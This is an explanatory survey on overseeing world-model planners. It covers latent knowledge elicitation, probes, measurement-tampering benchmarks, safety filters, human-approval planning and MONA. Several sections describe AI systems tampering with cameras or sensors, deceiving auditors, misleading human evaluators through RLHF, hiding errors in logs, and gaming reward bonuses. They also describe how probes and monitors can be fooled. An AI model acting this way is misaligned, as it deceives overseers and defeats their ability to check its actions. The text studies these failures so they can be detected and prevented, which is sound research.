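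By November 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped to examine the reason for a prediction instead of training a reporter. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the example of the vault and its cameras. Normally the predictor predicts that the camera will show a diamond because the diamond stays where it is. If it predicts the same image for a new plan because somebody will tamper with the camera, the image has a different cause, and a detector could flag the plan. This would not require translating the predictor's concepts. But the detector would need a precise account of what counts as the same reason, or it would also flag harmless plans that protect the diamond in a new way.

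In October 2024, the Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* described most of the approaches in the original ELK report as "alternatives that we are no longer pursuing". The following year ARC took up a narrower mathematical goal, which *Competing with sampling* explains. ARC aims to estimate a network's average output by analyzing its structure, at least as accurately as by running it on random inputs for the same computing time.

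The post gives an example of why this could matter for rare disasters. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if it meets three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Finding the joint probability by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

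ARC intends the explanations behind such estimates for an algorithm, not for human readers. The explanations may be as large as the network itself and just as incomprehensible. Applied to the SmartVault, this line of work could at best warn the reviewer that something is wrong with a plan. It would still not give the reviewer a preview that shows the real diamond.

The most recent account is the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which gives one researcher's personal view. It still gives hacked cameras as a reason to want anomaly detection, but describes that work as "mostly on the back burner". The researcher cannot say how the method would work, and reports that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC's central results are now estimation algorithms, particularly for networks with random weights, and ARC has opened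 a public contest to improve them.

No one has found the solution that Christiano and colleagues hoped for. They came closer to their other hope, since the counterexamples give fairly specific reasons why training on human answers can fail. ARC's estimation methods have led to mathematical progress on random networks and small trained ones, but not on models that predict video.

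## Reading specific consequences from latent states

The reporter that Christiano and colleagues hoped to train would answer any question about the vault. A developer who worries about one kind of accident can instead train a small network to answer a single question from the latent state, such as "Does anything break?" The reviewer then sees the probability beside the decoded picture or in place of it.

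### Training a probe and a prediction head

For the household robot, a developer could train such a classifier, or probe, like this:

1. Record the robot at work and run the encoder on each moment to get a latent state s.
2. Label each moment y = 1 if something in the room is broken and y = 0 if not.
3. Freeze the world model and fit a list of weights w and a number b so that p = σ(w · s + b) predicts the label. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability.
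4. Test the probe on recordings kept out of training.
5. Before the robot acts, apply the probe to every predicted state ŝ in the rollout.

The loss for one moment is

ℓ = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

Suppose the latent state has only two numbers, and the second happens to track the vase's tilt. The vase is upright in s = (0.3, 0.1) and on its side in s = (0.3, 0.9). With w and b at zero, p is 0.5 for both states and the loss is 0.69. With w = (0, 6) and b = −3, the probe gives the upright vase an 8 percent chance of being broken and the fallen one 92 percent, and the loss drops to 0.09. The same probe would give a predicted state of (0.2, 0.7) a 77 percent chance that the vase is broken.

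Step 5 needs its own test because a probe that works on encoded states may fail on predicted ones. De Vries and colleagues found that the two could lie far apart in MuZero. The tester should use the model to predict several steps ahead, apply the probe to the predicted state, and compare the probe's output with what happened.

A prediction head is an extra output that forecasts one named consequence from the latent state. Its label might be 1 if anything breaks within the next ten steps. Developers can train it together with the world model by adding its loss to the model's own, L = L_model + β ℓ. Joint training matters most for a value-equivalent model, which may give a fallen vase and an upright one the same latent state. If each outcome occurs half the time, the head's best prediction from the merged state is p = 0.5, with a loss of 0.69 every time. Separating the two outcomes brings that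 loss close to zero, so joint training pushes the model to give them different latent states. A probe or decoder added afterwards can't change the latent states in this way.

### Turning a question into a value function

Many questions about a plan concern a stretch of time, such as how long the robot has before it hits something. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, showed how to put such questions in the form that reinforcement learning already uses for reward. A general value function predicts the future total of any quantity, not only reward, and its designer specifies four things:

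- π, the policy the question is about
- r, the amount to add on reaching each state
- γ, the probability of continuing from each state instead of stopping
- z, a final amount to add at the stopping point

The answer is the expected total, q(s, a) = E[ r(S₁) + … + r(S_T) + z(S_T) ], where counting stops at step T.

To predict the time to an obstacle, Sutton and colleagues set r to 1 everywhere and z to 0, and stopped counting when the front proximity sensor passed a threshold. Their robot learned to predict this time accurately by driving at a wall. A second predictor learned how long the robot would take to stop spinning on carpet, then adjusted when the researchers held the robot in the air and again when they put it on a wooden floor. For the household robot, r could be 0 and counting could stop at the first breakage or on arrival, where z would be 1 for a breakage and 0 for arrival. The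 expected total is then the probability that something breaks on the way.

The robot can learn from a trip before finishing it. After each step, the learning algorithm moves the old prediction toward the amount just counted plus the new prediction. It can also learn about one policy while the robot follows another, so it can use the same experience to answer many questions. White, Modayil and Sutton (2012) recall in *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* that they had already learned thousands of general value functions in real time on a mobile robot, but about only one policy at a time.

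Sutton and colleagues see it as an advantage that people can check an answer's accuracy against sensor data. For oversight, this reliance on sensors brings back the problem of tampered cameras. The first predictor forecasts when a sensor will pass a threshold, so putting tape over the sensor would change the correct answer without moving the wall.

### Recovering the outcome an agent expects

A score alone can't show which future an agent expects. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proves this for agents trained by Q-learning, which estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. The proof uses two paths from the same starting point, both with a total reward of 2. The starting value is 2 either way, so an observer can't tell from it which path the agent expects to take.

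They collect the missing information during training. Next to each Q(s, a), the agent keeps a "belief map" H(s, a), which records the expected number of times it will later visit each state and take each action. Whenever training updates Q, it updates H by the same rule, with a count of visits in place of the reward. If the agent stores both as tables that start at zero, multiplying each expected visit count by its reward and adding up the results gives exactly Q. This match is not guaranteed when neural networks replace the tables.

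In blackjack, Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of games. The second agent's belief map exaggerated the chance of going bust after taking another card, which explained why it stopped early. A simulation of future games would have shown what was likely to happen but not the mistaken expectation behind the choice. In a taxi game, the maps for the two best actions showed different but equally good routes.

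People can also use a belief map to predict consequences that nobody asked about during training. If they replace the rewards with a list that has a 1 for every breakage and a 0 for everything else, the same multiplication gives the expected number of breakages. This works only if the map distinguishes a broken vase from an intact one. Yau and colleagues also say their method suits small problems that are easy to visualize.

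### What a successful probe shows

If a probe does well on new examples, the activations contain enough information to tell the labelled cases apart, but the network may not use that information. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* describes a clear case of this.

In that 2026 paper, a small language model had to judge whether conclusions followed from their premises. It answered yes in all 1,200 trials, and half of those answers were wrong. A probe on the same model's activations classified 90 percent of the trials correctly, including trials with kinds of argument that were not in its training data.

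Information that the planner ignores, such as the falling vase, can be the most valuable to a reviewer. But decoding it with a probe does not explain why the planner chose the route. Researchers who want to explain an agent's choices, including those who look for plans inside model-free agents, need evidence that the agent uses the information the probe decodes.

A more serious problem is that a probe may read something merely correlated with the fact the reviewer wants to know. If the vase fell in every recording where the robot's elbow came near the shelf, and in no others, a probe that reads the elbow's position can get every label right. The human simulator in the SmartVault is a more elaborate case of the same failure.

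Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, produced this failure on purpose. The study gave a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, in its prompt, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. After training with rewards, Google's Gemma-2-9B gave the rival the wrong bit every time. Jayabahu then trained probes to read the true bit from the model's activations and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case labeled 1 gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case labeled 0. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

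| Cases used to train the probe | AUROC for the true bit in rival cases |
|---|---|
| Ally only | 0.006 |
| Ally and rival | 1.000 |

In ally cases, the true bit always matches the answer the model should give, so the labels can't determine which of the two the probe reads. The first probe had evidently learned to read the answer, and it was wrong in almost every rival case. The second probe also had about twice as many examples, which may explain some of the difference. Because the prompt states the bit, the probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt.

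Testing on more ally cases would not have exposed the problem. In another experiment, with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes scored perfectly on new ally cases but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival cases. The household robot's developers would likewise need recordings in which the elbow comes close to the vase but the vase stays upright, and others in which something other than the elbow knocks it over.

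### Changing the latent state

An intervention can test whether the network uses what a probe reads. The tester adds a multiple of the probe's weights to the latent state, s′ = s + αw, and runs the rest of the network from s′. If w represents a fallen vase, the rollout should contain the consequences of a fall, such as pieces on the floor that the robot has to drive around. If only the probe's output changes, the model's predictions don't depend on that direction.

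Jayabahu's interventions show that a probe can be accurate even when its direction has little influence on the model's answers. In the reward-trained Gemma model, adding the direction found by the perfect probe made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. He also tested a Gemma model that lied because of an instruction, using rival cases where the true bit was 1. At one layer, the perfect probe's direction could move the share of truthful answers only between 37 and 52 percent, while the direction from the less accurate ally-only probe moved it between 16 and 93 percent.

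A change in the output isn't conclusive either, because adding the same vector every time may push the model toward outputting "1" whatever the truth. A stronger test makes the change in both directions, from upright vase to fallen and from fallen to upright, and checks that unrelated predictions stay the same. The changes also have to be small enough that s′ still resembles states from training. Otherwise, a strange result may only reflect a strange input.

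### From easy questions to hard ones

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues measured how well probes trained on easy questions work on harder ones, which stand in for cases that people can't label. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when it was "Bob". For example, when checking addition, the Bob version accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

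The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe that had learned to track the truth should still answer correctly, while one that had learned to track the model's output should repeat Bob's mistakes. Averaged over the datasets, probes trained on Bob's own answers scored an AUROC of 0.53 for the truth, and probes trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, recovering 75 percent of the gap between those two scores. It recovered 89 percent when the test questions were no harder than the training questions.

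These results look much better than Jayabahu's 0.006, although both teams trained probes only where the model was truthful. The difference comes largely from which layer the probe reads. Mallen and colleagues found that probes on middle layers usually followed the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the output. Jayabahu's ally-only probes also read the true bit correctly at earlier layers and reversed only at later layers, nearer the answer. Mallen and colleagues suggest using the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well on ordinary test data as it does at the best layer. This rule requires no examples of lying.

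They also tried to detect Bob's contexts without reading the truth, by flagging activations unlike those from Alice's easy questions, and reached an AUROC of 0.95. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that the detectors were partly responding to the name. They replaced Alice and Bob with 32 names and tested the detectors on names absent from the detectors' training data. Detection got worse on most datasets, sometimes much worse. Some detectors still did very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

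### Benchmarks for measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets that are closer to the SmartVault than the quirky-model experiments, in which models make mistakes but nobody interferes with a sensor. In the simplest dataset, a short Python program puts a diamond object in a vault, and then a "protector" and a "robber" each run some code. Three measurements then record the shine of the shiniest object in the vault, the hardness of the hardest, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one example the robber takes the diamond, but all three measurements look right because a hard rock remains and the protector has rewritten the other two checks.

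The researchers fine-tuned a language model to predict the measurements from the code, then looked for ways to use its activations to tell real diamonds from faked ones. The training data consisted of 5,000 trusted programs, built from simple actions, in which the measurements were always correct, and another 20,000 in which some measurements were false. The detection methods received no labels showing which measurements were false.

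One method exploits failed tampering, such as when two measurements report a diamond and the third doesn't. Anyone can spot this inconsistency without knowing where the diamond is. The researchers trained a probe to separate such inconsistent cases from trusted ones, then applied it to cases where all three measurements reported a diamond. When real and fake diamonds were compared in pairs, the probe gave the real one the better score 93 percent of the time. A second probe, trained to separate trusted programs from untrusted ones when all the measurements were positive, reached 91 percent.

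The other datasets were harder. One consists of stories in which an AI system has to earn a profit but may deceive the auditor instead. The probe for inconsistent measurements did best there but was far from perfect, and probes trained only on trusted stories ranked real and fake profits in the wrong order more than half the time. In a dataset about whether programs are correct, no method beat the simple baselines.

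Roger and colleagues also made a version of the stories that states whether the auditor will find evidence of tampering. The method based on inconsistencies failed on this version, and they think this is because the probe learned to detect whether the auditor would find evidence, instead of whether tampering had occurred. Such a probe is close to the human simulator, and it appeared as soon as the auditor's view became easy to read from the text.

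These methods read the activations of a model as it predicts an action's results, so nobody has to carry out the action. Roger and colleagues therefore suggest using them to review dangerous actions in advance, with predicted measurements in place of real ones. They warn that a predictor that is right on average could still fail in the rare cases where an AI system is trying to take control. Their datasets are also fixed, so they don't test the probe against a search for plans that would get past it.

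*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) does not use activations, for a related reason. Earlier work had shown that an adversary can disguise them, so the paper uses influence functions instead, which estimate how much each training example contributed to an output.

### Safety filters for robots

Robot engineers already use classifiers on latent states to block dangerous actions automatically. This approach builds on an older method, reachability analysis, which computes the states from which a machine can still avoid failure and normally requires a hand-written description of the state. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) performs this calculation in a learned latent space instead. This helps with failures such as spills, which are easy to recognize in a picture but hard to define in equations.

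*AnySafe* (2025) summarizes how such a filter works. A world model learns from camera images, and a classifier ℓ(z) marks each latent state z as a failure or not. The filter then learns a safety value V inside the world model's imagined futures. Leaving out the discount factor, the usual equation is

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

where ℓ is negative in a failure and z′ is the state predicted after action a. A negative V means that failure has happened or that no action can now prevent it. Suppose the household robot's arm is swinging toward the vase. Nothing has broken, so ℓ = 0.6, but braking leads to a state with V = −0.2 and turning to one with V = −0.4. The value now is min{0.6, −0.2} = −0.2, so the filter should have stepped in earlier. Before each action, it checks the value of the predicted next state and substitutes a safer action if that value is too low.

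A filter can't respond to a hazard that its latent state omits. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) studies heat, which an ordinary camera doesn't record. In its simulation, a vehicle overheats in a hot region, but the color image shows the damage only after the vehicle leaves. An infrared image shows the temperature throughout. The researchers wanted to know whether a filter trained on incomplete images learns to prevent the damage or only to keep it from appearing in the images. The second kind of filter could keep the vehicle inside the hot region, where the color image doesn't show the damage.

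Even when the camera shows the hazard, the encoder may leave it out of the latent state. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compared three latent states for filtering: the planner's own, one trained jointly, and a separate one for safety. The test scenes contained a block visible only in the camera image. With all three filters set to let through about the same share of hazards, the one using the separate safety latent refused about half as many safe actions as the other two.

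They also found that a filter that doesn't detect the block can stay within its overall limit on missed hazards while missing a much larger share of the hazards the block causes. Suppose a test includes 1,000 hazards, 20 of them from the block, and the limit allows the filter to miss 2 percent. A filter that misses all 20 and no others passes. Developers therefore have to report results for each kind of hazard, which again requires someone to list the kinds.

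Simulation can supply labels that don't depend on what a camera shows. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) trains a camera-only filter for a wheeled robot to imitate a teacher that has the simulator's exact state, including the position of a moving person. The filter can learn only what a short series of images reveals, such as the movements of a person in view. A household simulator could correctly label every fall of a vase even with the camera covered, but only if the simulation included a breakable vase.

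### Heads and decoders compared

A probe takes very little compute to run. For LeWorldModel, a linear probe needs only 193 weights, so it could check all the thousands of states in a standard search, while a person can look at only a few decoded images. A probe is also better suited to small objects than a decoder trained on pixels, because its entire training loss can be about one such object.

The drawback is that a probe detects only the kind of consequence it was trained to detect. One trained on broken vases and glasses may not respond to a cracked tile, and a breakage probe will not detect that the robot is about to shut the cat in a cupboard. A person watching a decoded video might notice the cat at once. AnySafe relaxes this limit somewhat by letting the user specify a failure with an image when the robot is already in use. The user could supply a photograph of a cat in a cupboard,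 but would still have to anticipate that failure.

Adding more questions also produces more false warnings. If each of 20 probes wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless plans, and their mistakes are independent, about a third of harmless plans will get at least one warning. Real accidents are rare, so most warnings will be false even with one good probe. Suppose 10 plans in 1,000 would break something, and the probe catches 9 of them but also flags 5 percent of the rest. The reviewer gets about 58 warnings, of which 9 are real.

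A probe can screen every candidate plan, and a reviewer can then watch the decoded rollout of any plan the probe flags. If the rollout shows a vase upright on its shelf but the probe gives a 90 percent chance that the vase is broken, either the decoder or the probe is wrong, or both are, and the reviewer has a specific reason to hold the robot back and look at the shelf.

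## Choosing plans by human approval of their predicted outcomes

Like the SmartVault, a planner can search for plans whose predicted outcomes score highest on a reward model, a network that predicts how a person would rate each outcome. The method has worked in experiments where people could recognize bad outcomes. When they can't, the search favors plans that people would rate too highly.

### Labeling imagined behavior

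ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization", lets an agent learn about dangerous states without visiting them. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, describe the procedure:

1. Train a world model on recorded behavior.
2. Search the model for imagined trajectories whose labels would be informative.
3. Ask the user to label each step of them as good, unsafe or neutral.
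4. Train several networks on the labels, average their predictions to get a reward model, and return to step 2.
5. Once the user is satisfied with what the reward model rates as good and bad, let a planner use it in the real environment.

The search in step 2 looks for four kinds of trajectory. Some have the highest predicted reward, which exposes behavior that the reward model wrongly rates as good. Some have the lowest, which adds examples of danger. Others are those on which the networks disagree most, or those least like the trajectories the user has already labeled. In each case ReQueST maximizes

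J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how well the trajectory τ fits the description, p(τ) is the probability that the world model gives it, and λ controls how realistic it has to be.

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap near the opposite corner of the map. The first labels came from demonstrations that moved up and to the right until they reached the goal, and the reward model wrongly extrapolated from them, predicting even higher reward further in that direction. The trajectories with the highest predicted reward therefore ended in the upper right corner. The user labeled them neutral, which corrected the mistake before the agent acted on it. The finished reward model identified every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents whose reward models learned only from real trajectories failed 75 percent of the time.

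Reddy and colleagues designed this task to make the contrast clear. Real training trajectories rarely got near the trap, while the imagined ones could put the agent anywhere on the map. When the agent started from the same place in testing as in training, ReQueST did no better than the other methods, and sometimes worse. The user was a program with access to the true reward, so the experiments tested the choice of questions but not human judgment.

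### People judging an imagined arena

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried the method with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*. Their agent saw a three-dimensional arena from a first-person view and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a switch. In one version, the agent could fall off the edge of the arena.

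Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena and trying not to fall, and the researchers trained a world model on the recordings. One contractor then spent ten hours watching short clips generated by that model and drawing a reward sketch for each, a curve showing how well the agent was doing at every moment. To act, the agent compared 128 random action sequences of 100 steps each, carried out the first 50 steps of the best one, and replanned.

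Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training with a standard model-free method, and all the falls in ReQueST training were mistakes contractors made while exploring. The standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on the platform. It then ate all three apples, while the ReQueST agent ate about two.

The researchers also repeated the whole process without any recordings that contained a fall, and the agent was about as safe as before. The contractor could still give a low rating to an imagined approach to the edge. Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge that some dangers have no such approach to rate, as when a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. There may likewise be little warning before a household robot's elbow touches the vase.

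In another version of the arena, the distance between two red blocks set the reward signal, so the agent could change its reward by bumping into them. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart and barely ate any apples. The ReQueST agent planned with a model of human judgments, so it gained nothing by moving the blocks, and it was the only agent that could do the task.

People can evidently give useful feedback on imagined video, but watching this agent in the world model would not have been enough to approve it. Rahtz and colleagues considered that check and decided against it because their model did not stay coherent and accurate over a whole 900-step episode. Rollouts were more useful for explaining failures. When the agent turned away from an apple in plain view, the researchers looked at the rollouts it had rejected and found one that led to the apple, but the reward model had not responded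 to it.

### Selection and the Goodhart effect

A Goodhart effect occurs when optimizing a measure makes it diverge from what it stands for. Human approval of predicted outcomes can diverge from their true value because reviewers judge inconsistently, the world model makes mistakes that the planner exploits, or some outcomes look good but are bad.

These causes need different checks. A second opinion helps with inconsistent judgment but not with a wrong prediction, since both reviewers watch the same rollout. A recording of what the robot did will expose a wrong prediction. It may not reveal an outcome that looks good but is bad, because the recording may look good too.

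To see how much the search matters, suppose that a plan's true value V follows a standard normal distribution and the reviewer's approval is A = V + e, where e is independent noise with the same distribution. Half the variance in approval is then noise, so a plan with approval A has an expected true value of A/2. If m is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, the most approved of N plans has an expected approval of √2 · m and an expected true value of m/√2.

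Now let one plan in 1,000 be a tampering plan, with an approval of 8 and a true value of −10. Ordinary plans almost never reach an approval of 8, so the planner picks a tampering plan whenever there is one among the candidates. The chance of that is 1 − 0.999ᴺ, and the expected true value of the choice is

0.999ᴺ · m/√2 − 10(1 − 0.999ᴺ)

| Plans compared | Chance of a tampering plan | Expected approval of the choice | Expected true value | Expected true value if no plan tampers |
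|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.0 | 0.65 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6.7 | −5.5 | 2.3 |

True value peaks at about 1.1, when the planner compares about 27 plans, and then falls. Approval rises all the way down the table, so the reviewer sees no sign of this decline. Noise alone does less harm because more search still leads to better plans, even though the chosen plan's true value is only half its approval.

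If the developers average the judgments of four reviewers, the expected value of the best of 1,000 plans rises from 2.3 to 2.9 when no plan tampers. When some plans tamper, it rises only from −5.5 to −5.3, because all four reviewers approve of the tampering.

The danger depends on how rare such plans are and how hard the planner searches. If only one plan in a million tampered, comparing 1,000 would be almost harmless, with an expected value of 2.28. Nobody knows this rate in advance for a real planner. A planner that improves its candidates step by step, as ReQueST does when it looks for informative trajectories, can also reach plans that random sampling would almost never produce.

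### Plans that exploit the world model

A planner is most likely to pick plans that its model overrates where the model is least accurate. Suppose the household robot compares 100 routes, each with a true score of 12. Fifty are familiar, and the model's errors in scoring them have a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 50 run through a part of the house with few recordings, where the standard deviation is 4. The highest predicted score will be about 13 among the familiar routes and about 21 among the unfamiliar ones. The planner will nearly always pick an unfamiliar route, and the preview will show it going better than it really would.

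Reddy and colleagues had a related problem in a car-racing game. When their search could choose the imagined states freely, it produced trajectories people could not understand, even with a large penalty for unrealistic ones. They had to constrain each state to follow the world model's prediction from the previous one.

In the arena experiment, the sketches rewarded closeness to an apple, which would have taught the agent to stand next to one forever. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added a bonus for eating, which the planner awarded when the predicted reward rose to at least 0.7 and then dropped to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. But apples sometimes flickered in and out of view in the model's rollouts, and an apple that vanished next to the agent would have met the same condition. The agent also found a way to collect the bonus without any world model error, by walking up to an apple, turning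 sharply away so that the predicted reward dropped, and then turning back to do it again.

Before deployment, ReQueST searches for trajectories that the reward model rates highly. This is a good way to find faults in the reward model that people can recognize. For example, a person who watches the agent turn back and forth in front of an apple can see that it isn't eating. The search doesn't help with outcomes that fool people, because the user would label them good and the next version of the reward model would learn to prefer them.

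### Outcomes that look better than they are

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens when people judge behavior they can only partly observe. The paper studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer, but its mathematics also applies to a planner that searches for plans people will approve.

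Let G(s) be the true value of a sequence of events s, and O(s) what the reviewer observes of it. The reviewer has beliefs B(s′ | O(s)) about which sequence s′ took place, and judges the observations by their expected value:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′)

The overestimation error of s is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. Write E⁺ and E⁻ for the averages of these errors over everything a policy might do, J_obs for how good the policy looks on average, and J for how good it is. Then, for every policy,

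J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

When no policy both looks best and is best, the policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the one that is best, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. People therefore overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first "deceptive inflation". They call the second "overjustification" because the policy gives up true value to look good.

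The household robot can illustrate both. Suppose it hides the broken vase behind a photograph of the intact shelf, and that this plan takes six steps, like the one that pushes the camera aside. The plan then looks worth 14 points but is worth 4. A reviewer who sees an intact shelf but suspects, with probability q, that the vase is broken would score the plan at 14 − 10q. This beats the 12 points for going around the sofa as long as q is below 0.2. At q = 0.1, the reviewer would score the plan at 13, which is 9 points too high.

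A more suspicious reviewer causes the other problem. Suppose the robot could also pass the shelf safely in six steps by keeping its elbow in, for a true score of 14. The preview looks the same, so with q at 0.5 the reviewer scores this plan at only 9. The robot can win approval by adding a seventh step in which it shows the vase to the camera from close up. The true score and the reviewer's score are then both 13, which beats the sofa route, but the extra step lowers the true score by a point and a trusting reviewer would not have required it.

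Lang and colleagues' examples involve an assistant that installs software while a person reads the log. Training favors a command that hides errors if the person isn't suspicious enough of a missing message, and long logs that nobody wants to read if the person is too suspicious. In simulations of the first example, the assistant's behavior switched where the theory predicted. In the second, it did so in all but four cases.

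Knowing more about the reviewer's beliefs only partly solves the problem. Suppose two outcomes look identical and the reviewer considers them equally likely. We can then learn only the average of their values from the reviewer's approval. If that average is 10, the two values could be 10 and 10, 20 and 0, or −80 and 100, and more judgments of the same view would not show which. Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm a correct account of a simulated person's beliefs in four cases where ordinary RLHF had produced a poor policy. The algorithm found the best policy in three of them, though they attribute one of those successes to luck.

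### Evidence from language models

It is harder to establish whether ordinary training produces this kind of deception. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether an answer was correct, or ten minutes for a program. Training made people more likely to judge the outputs correct but barely changed how often they were correct.

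| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs approved, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences among chatbots | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, the two easiest tests for each problem | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained models invented statistics to support their answers and wrote tangled programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of. The evaluators put at least as much effort into judging the trained models' outputs as they did into judging the untrained models' outputs.

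These results have not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and prone to this kind of failure. When they corrected one of the experiments, which used questions and general preferences, they found no evidence for the original claim, and training appeared to make the answers more accurate. The programming experiment had a similar fault, because about 35 percent of the prompts reached the model with the end cut off.

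A model that can't read the whole problem has little chance of earning approval by solving it, so persuasion is the main thing left for it to learn. The original numbers are therefore poor evidence about well-run training. They may be better evidence about cases where a system can't do a task but can appear to have done it. In the LessWrong version of their critique, Chandna and colleagues say they do not dispute the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

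### Limiting the search

The most direct remedy is to search less. In the numerical example, suppose the planner proposes plans at random and the reviewer accepts the first one with an approval above 2. The reviewer will look at about 13 plans on average. The accepted plan has a 1.3 percent chance of being a tampering plan, and its expected true value is 1.2, compared with −5.5 for the most approved of 1,000 plans.

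Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, generalizes this idea. The agent picks at random from the top fraction f of plans drawn from some ordinary distribution, such as the plans a person might try. If one ordinary plan in 1,000 tampers, the chance of picking a plan that tampers is at most 0.001/f, however many plans the agent generates. Picking from the top tenth gives a 1 percent chance of tampering and an expected true value of 1.1, while picking from the top hundredth gives a 10 percent chance and an expected true value of 0.7.

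Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, object that the fraction and the distribution are hard to choose. They are also skeptical of the more common method of penalizing a trained policy for moving away from its starting point. The distance moved doesn't measure how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise, and developers who can't detect the failures can't easily tell how strong the penalty should be.

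The protection also disappears, even if the reviewer sees only a dozen plans, when the planner uses each rejection to make the next plan more acceptable, because it is then searching for approval again. A small search does not guarantee protection either. The arena agent compared only 128 simple action sequences at a time, and it still found a way to collect the bonus without eating.

### Penalizing uncertain rollouts

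Developers can also lower a plan's score when the model's prediction is uncertain. In the example with 100 routes, subtracting 2.25 standard deviations from each score brings the best familiar route and the best unfamiliar route back to about 12 on average, so the planner no longer favors routes that the model predicts badly. This requires a good estimate of the model's error, and disagreement between models becomes a poor estimate late in a rollout.

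ReQueST's λ term has a similar effect, but it applies to the questions put to the user, not to the agent's final plans. The best strength for it depended on the task. In the racing game, trajectories that strictly followed the world model worked best. In the navigation task, the same restriction would have kept the user from being asked about the trap. A strong penalty on unfamiliar plans in deployment would similarly rule out some good ones.

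How raters score unclear clips also affects which plan is chosen. Rahtz and colleagues told their contractor to give a rating of 0 when a clip was too blurry to follow and −10 when the agent got too close to the edge. That is sensible advice for a person, but a planner using those ratings would choose a plan whose predicted video becomes blurry over one whose video clearly shows a fall.

No penalty on uncertainty helps against a tampered camera if the model predicts the resulting image confidently and correctly.

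### Approving actions by foresight

Farquhar and colleagues' own proposal changes what the agent can gain from a tampering plan. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose each action for the sum of all the rewards that follow. MONA trains it to choose the action that maximizes

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. If a later step earns a high reward, training does not give any credit for it to the earlier steps.

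In one example, the robot can push the camera aside in one step and then knock the vase over unseen. Ordinary training credits the push with everything that follows, for a total of 14, compared with 12 for the route around the sofa. Under MONA, the overseer estimates the value of the push. The push leaves the robot in its starting place, and the best acceptable route from there is worth 12, so the push is worth −1 + 12 = 11. A first step around the sofa is worth −1 + 13 = 12. The robot therefore takes that step, without the overseer having to work out the purpose of the push.

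Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a small grid, usually four squares by four, where an agent has to push a box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want the agent to push in one box, but it can earn more by blocking the camera's view with one of the two boxes and then pushing both in.

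In the main experiment, the agent planned with value iteration, a method that works backward from future rewards. When approval was accurate and the agent looked only one step ahead, it pushed in one box as intended. It became more likely to block the camera as the researchers extended its horizon. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise there was a horizon at which it performed well without tampering. In a variant with four translucent boxes, the researchers varied how many boxes it took to block the camera. The more boxes this took, the further the agent could look ahead without learning to block the camera.

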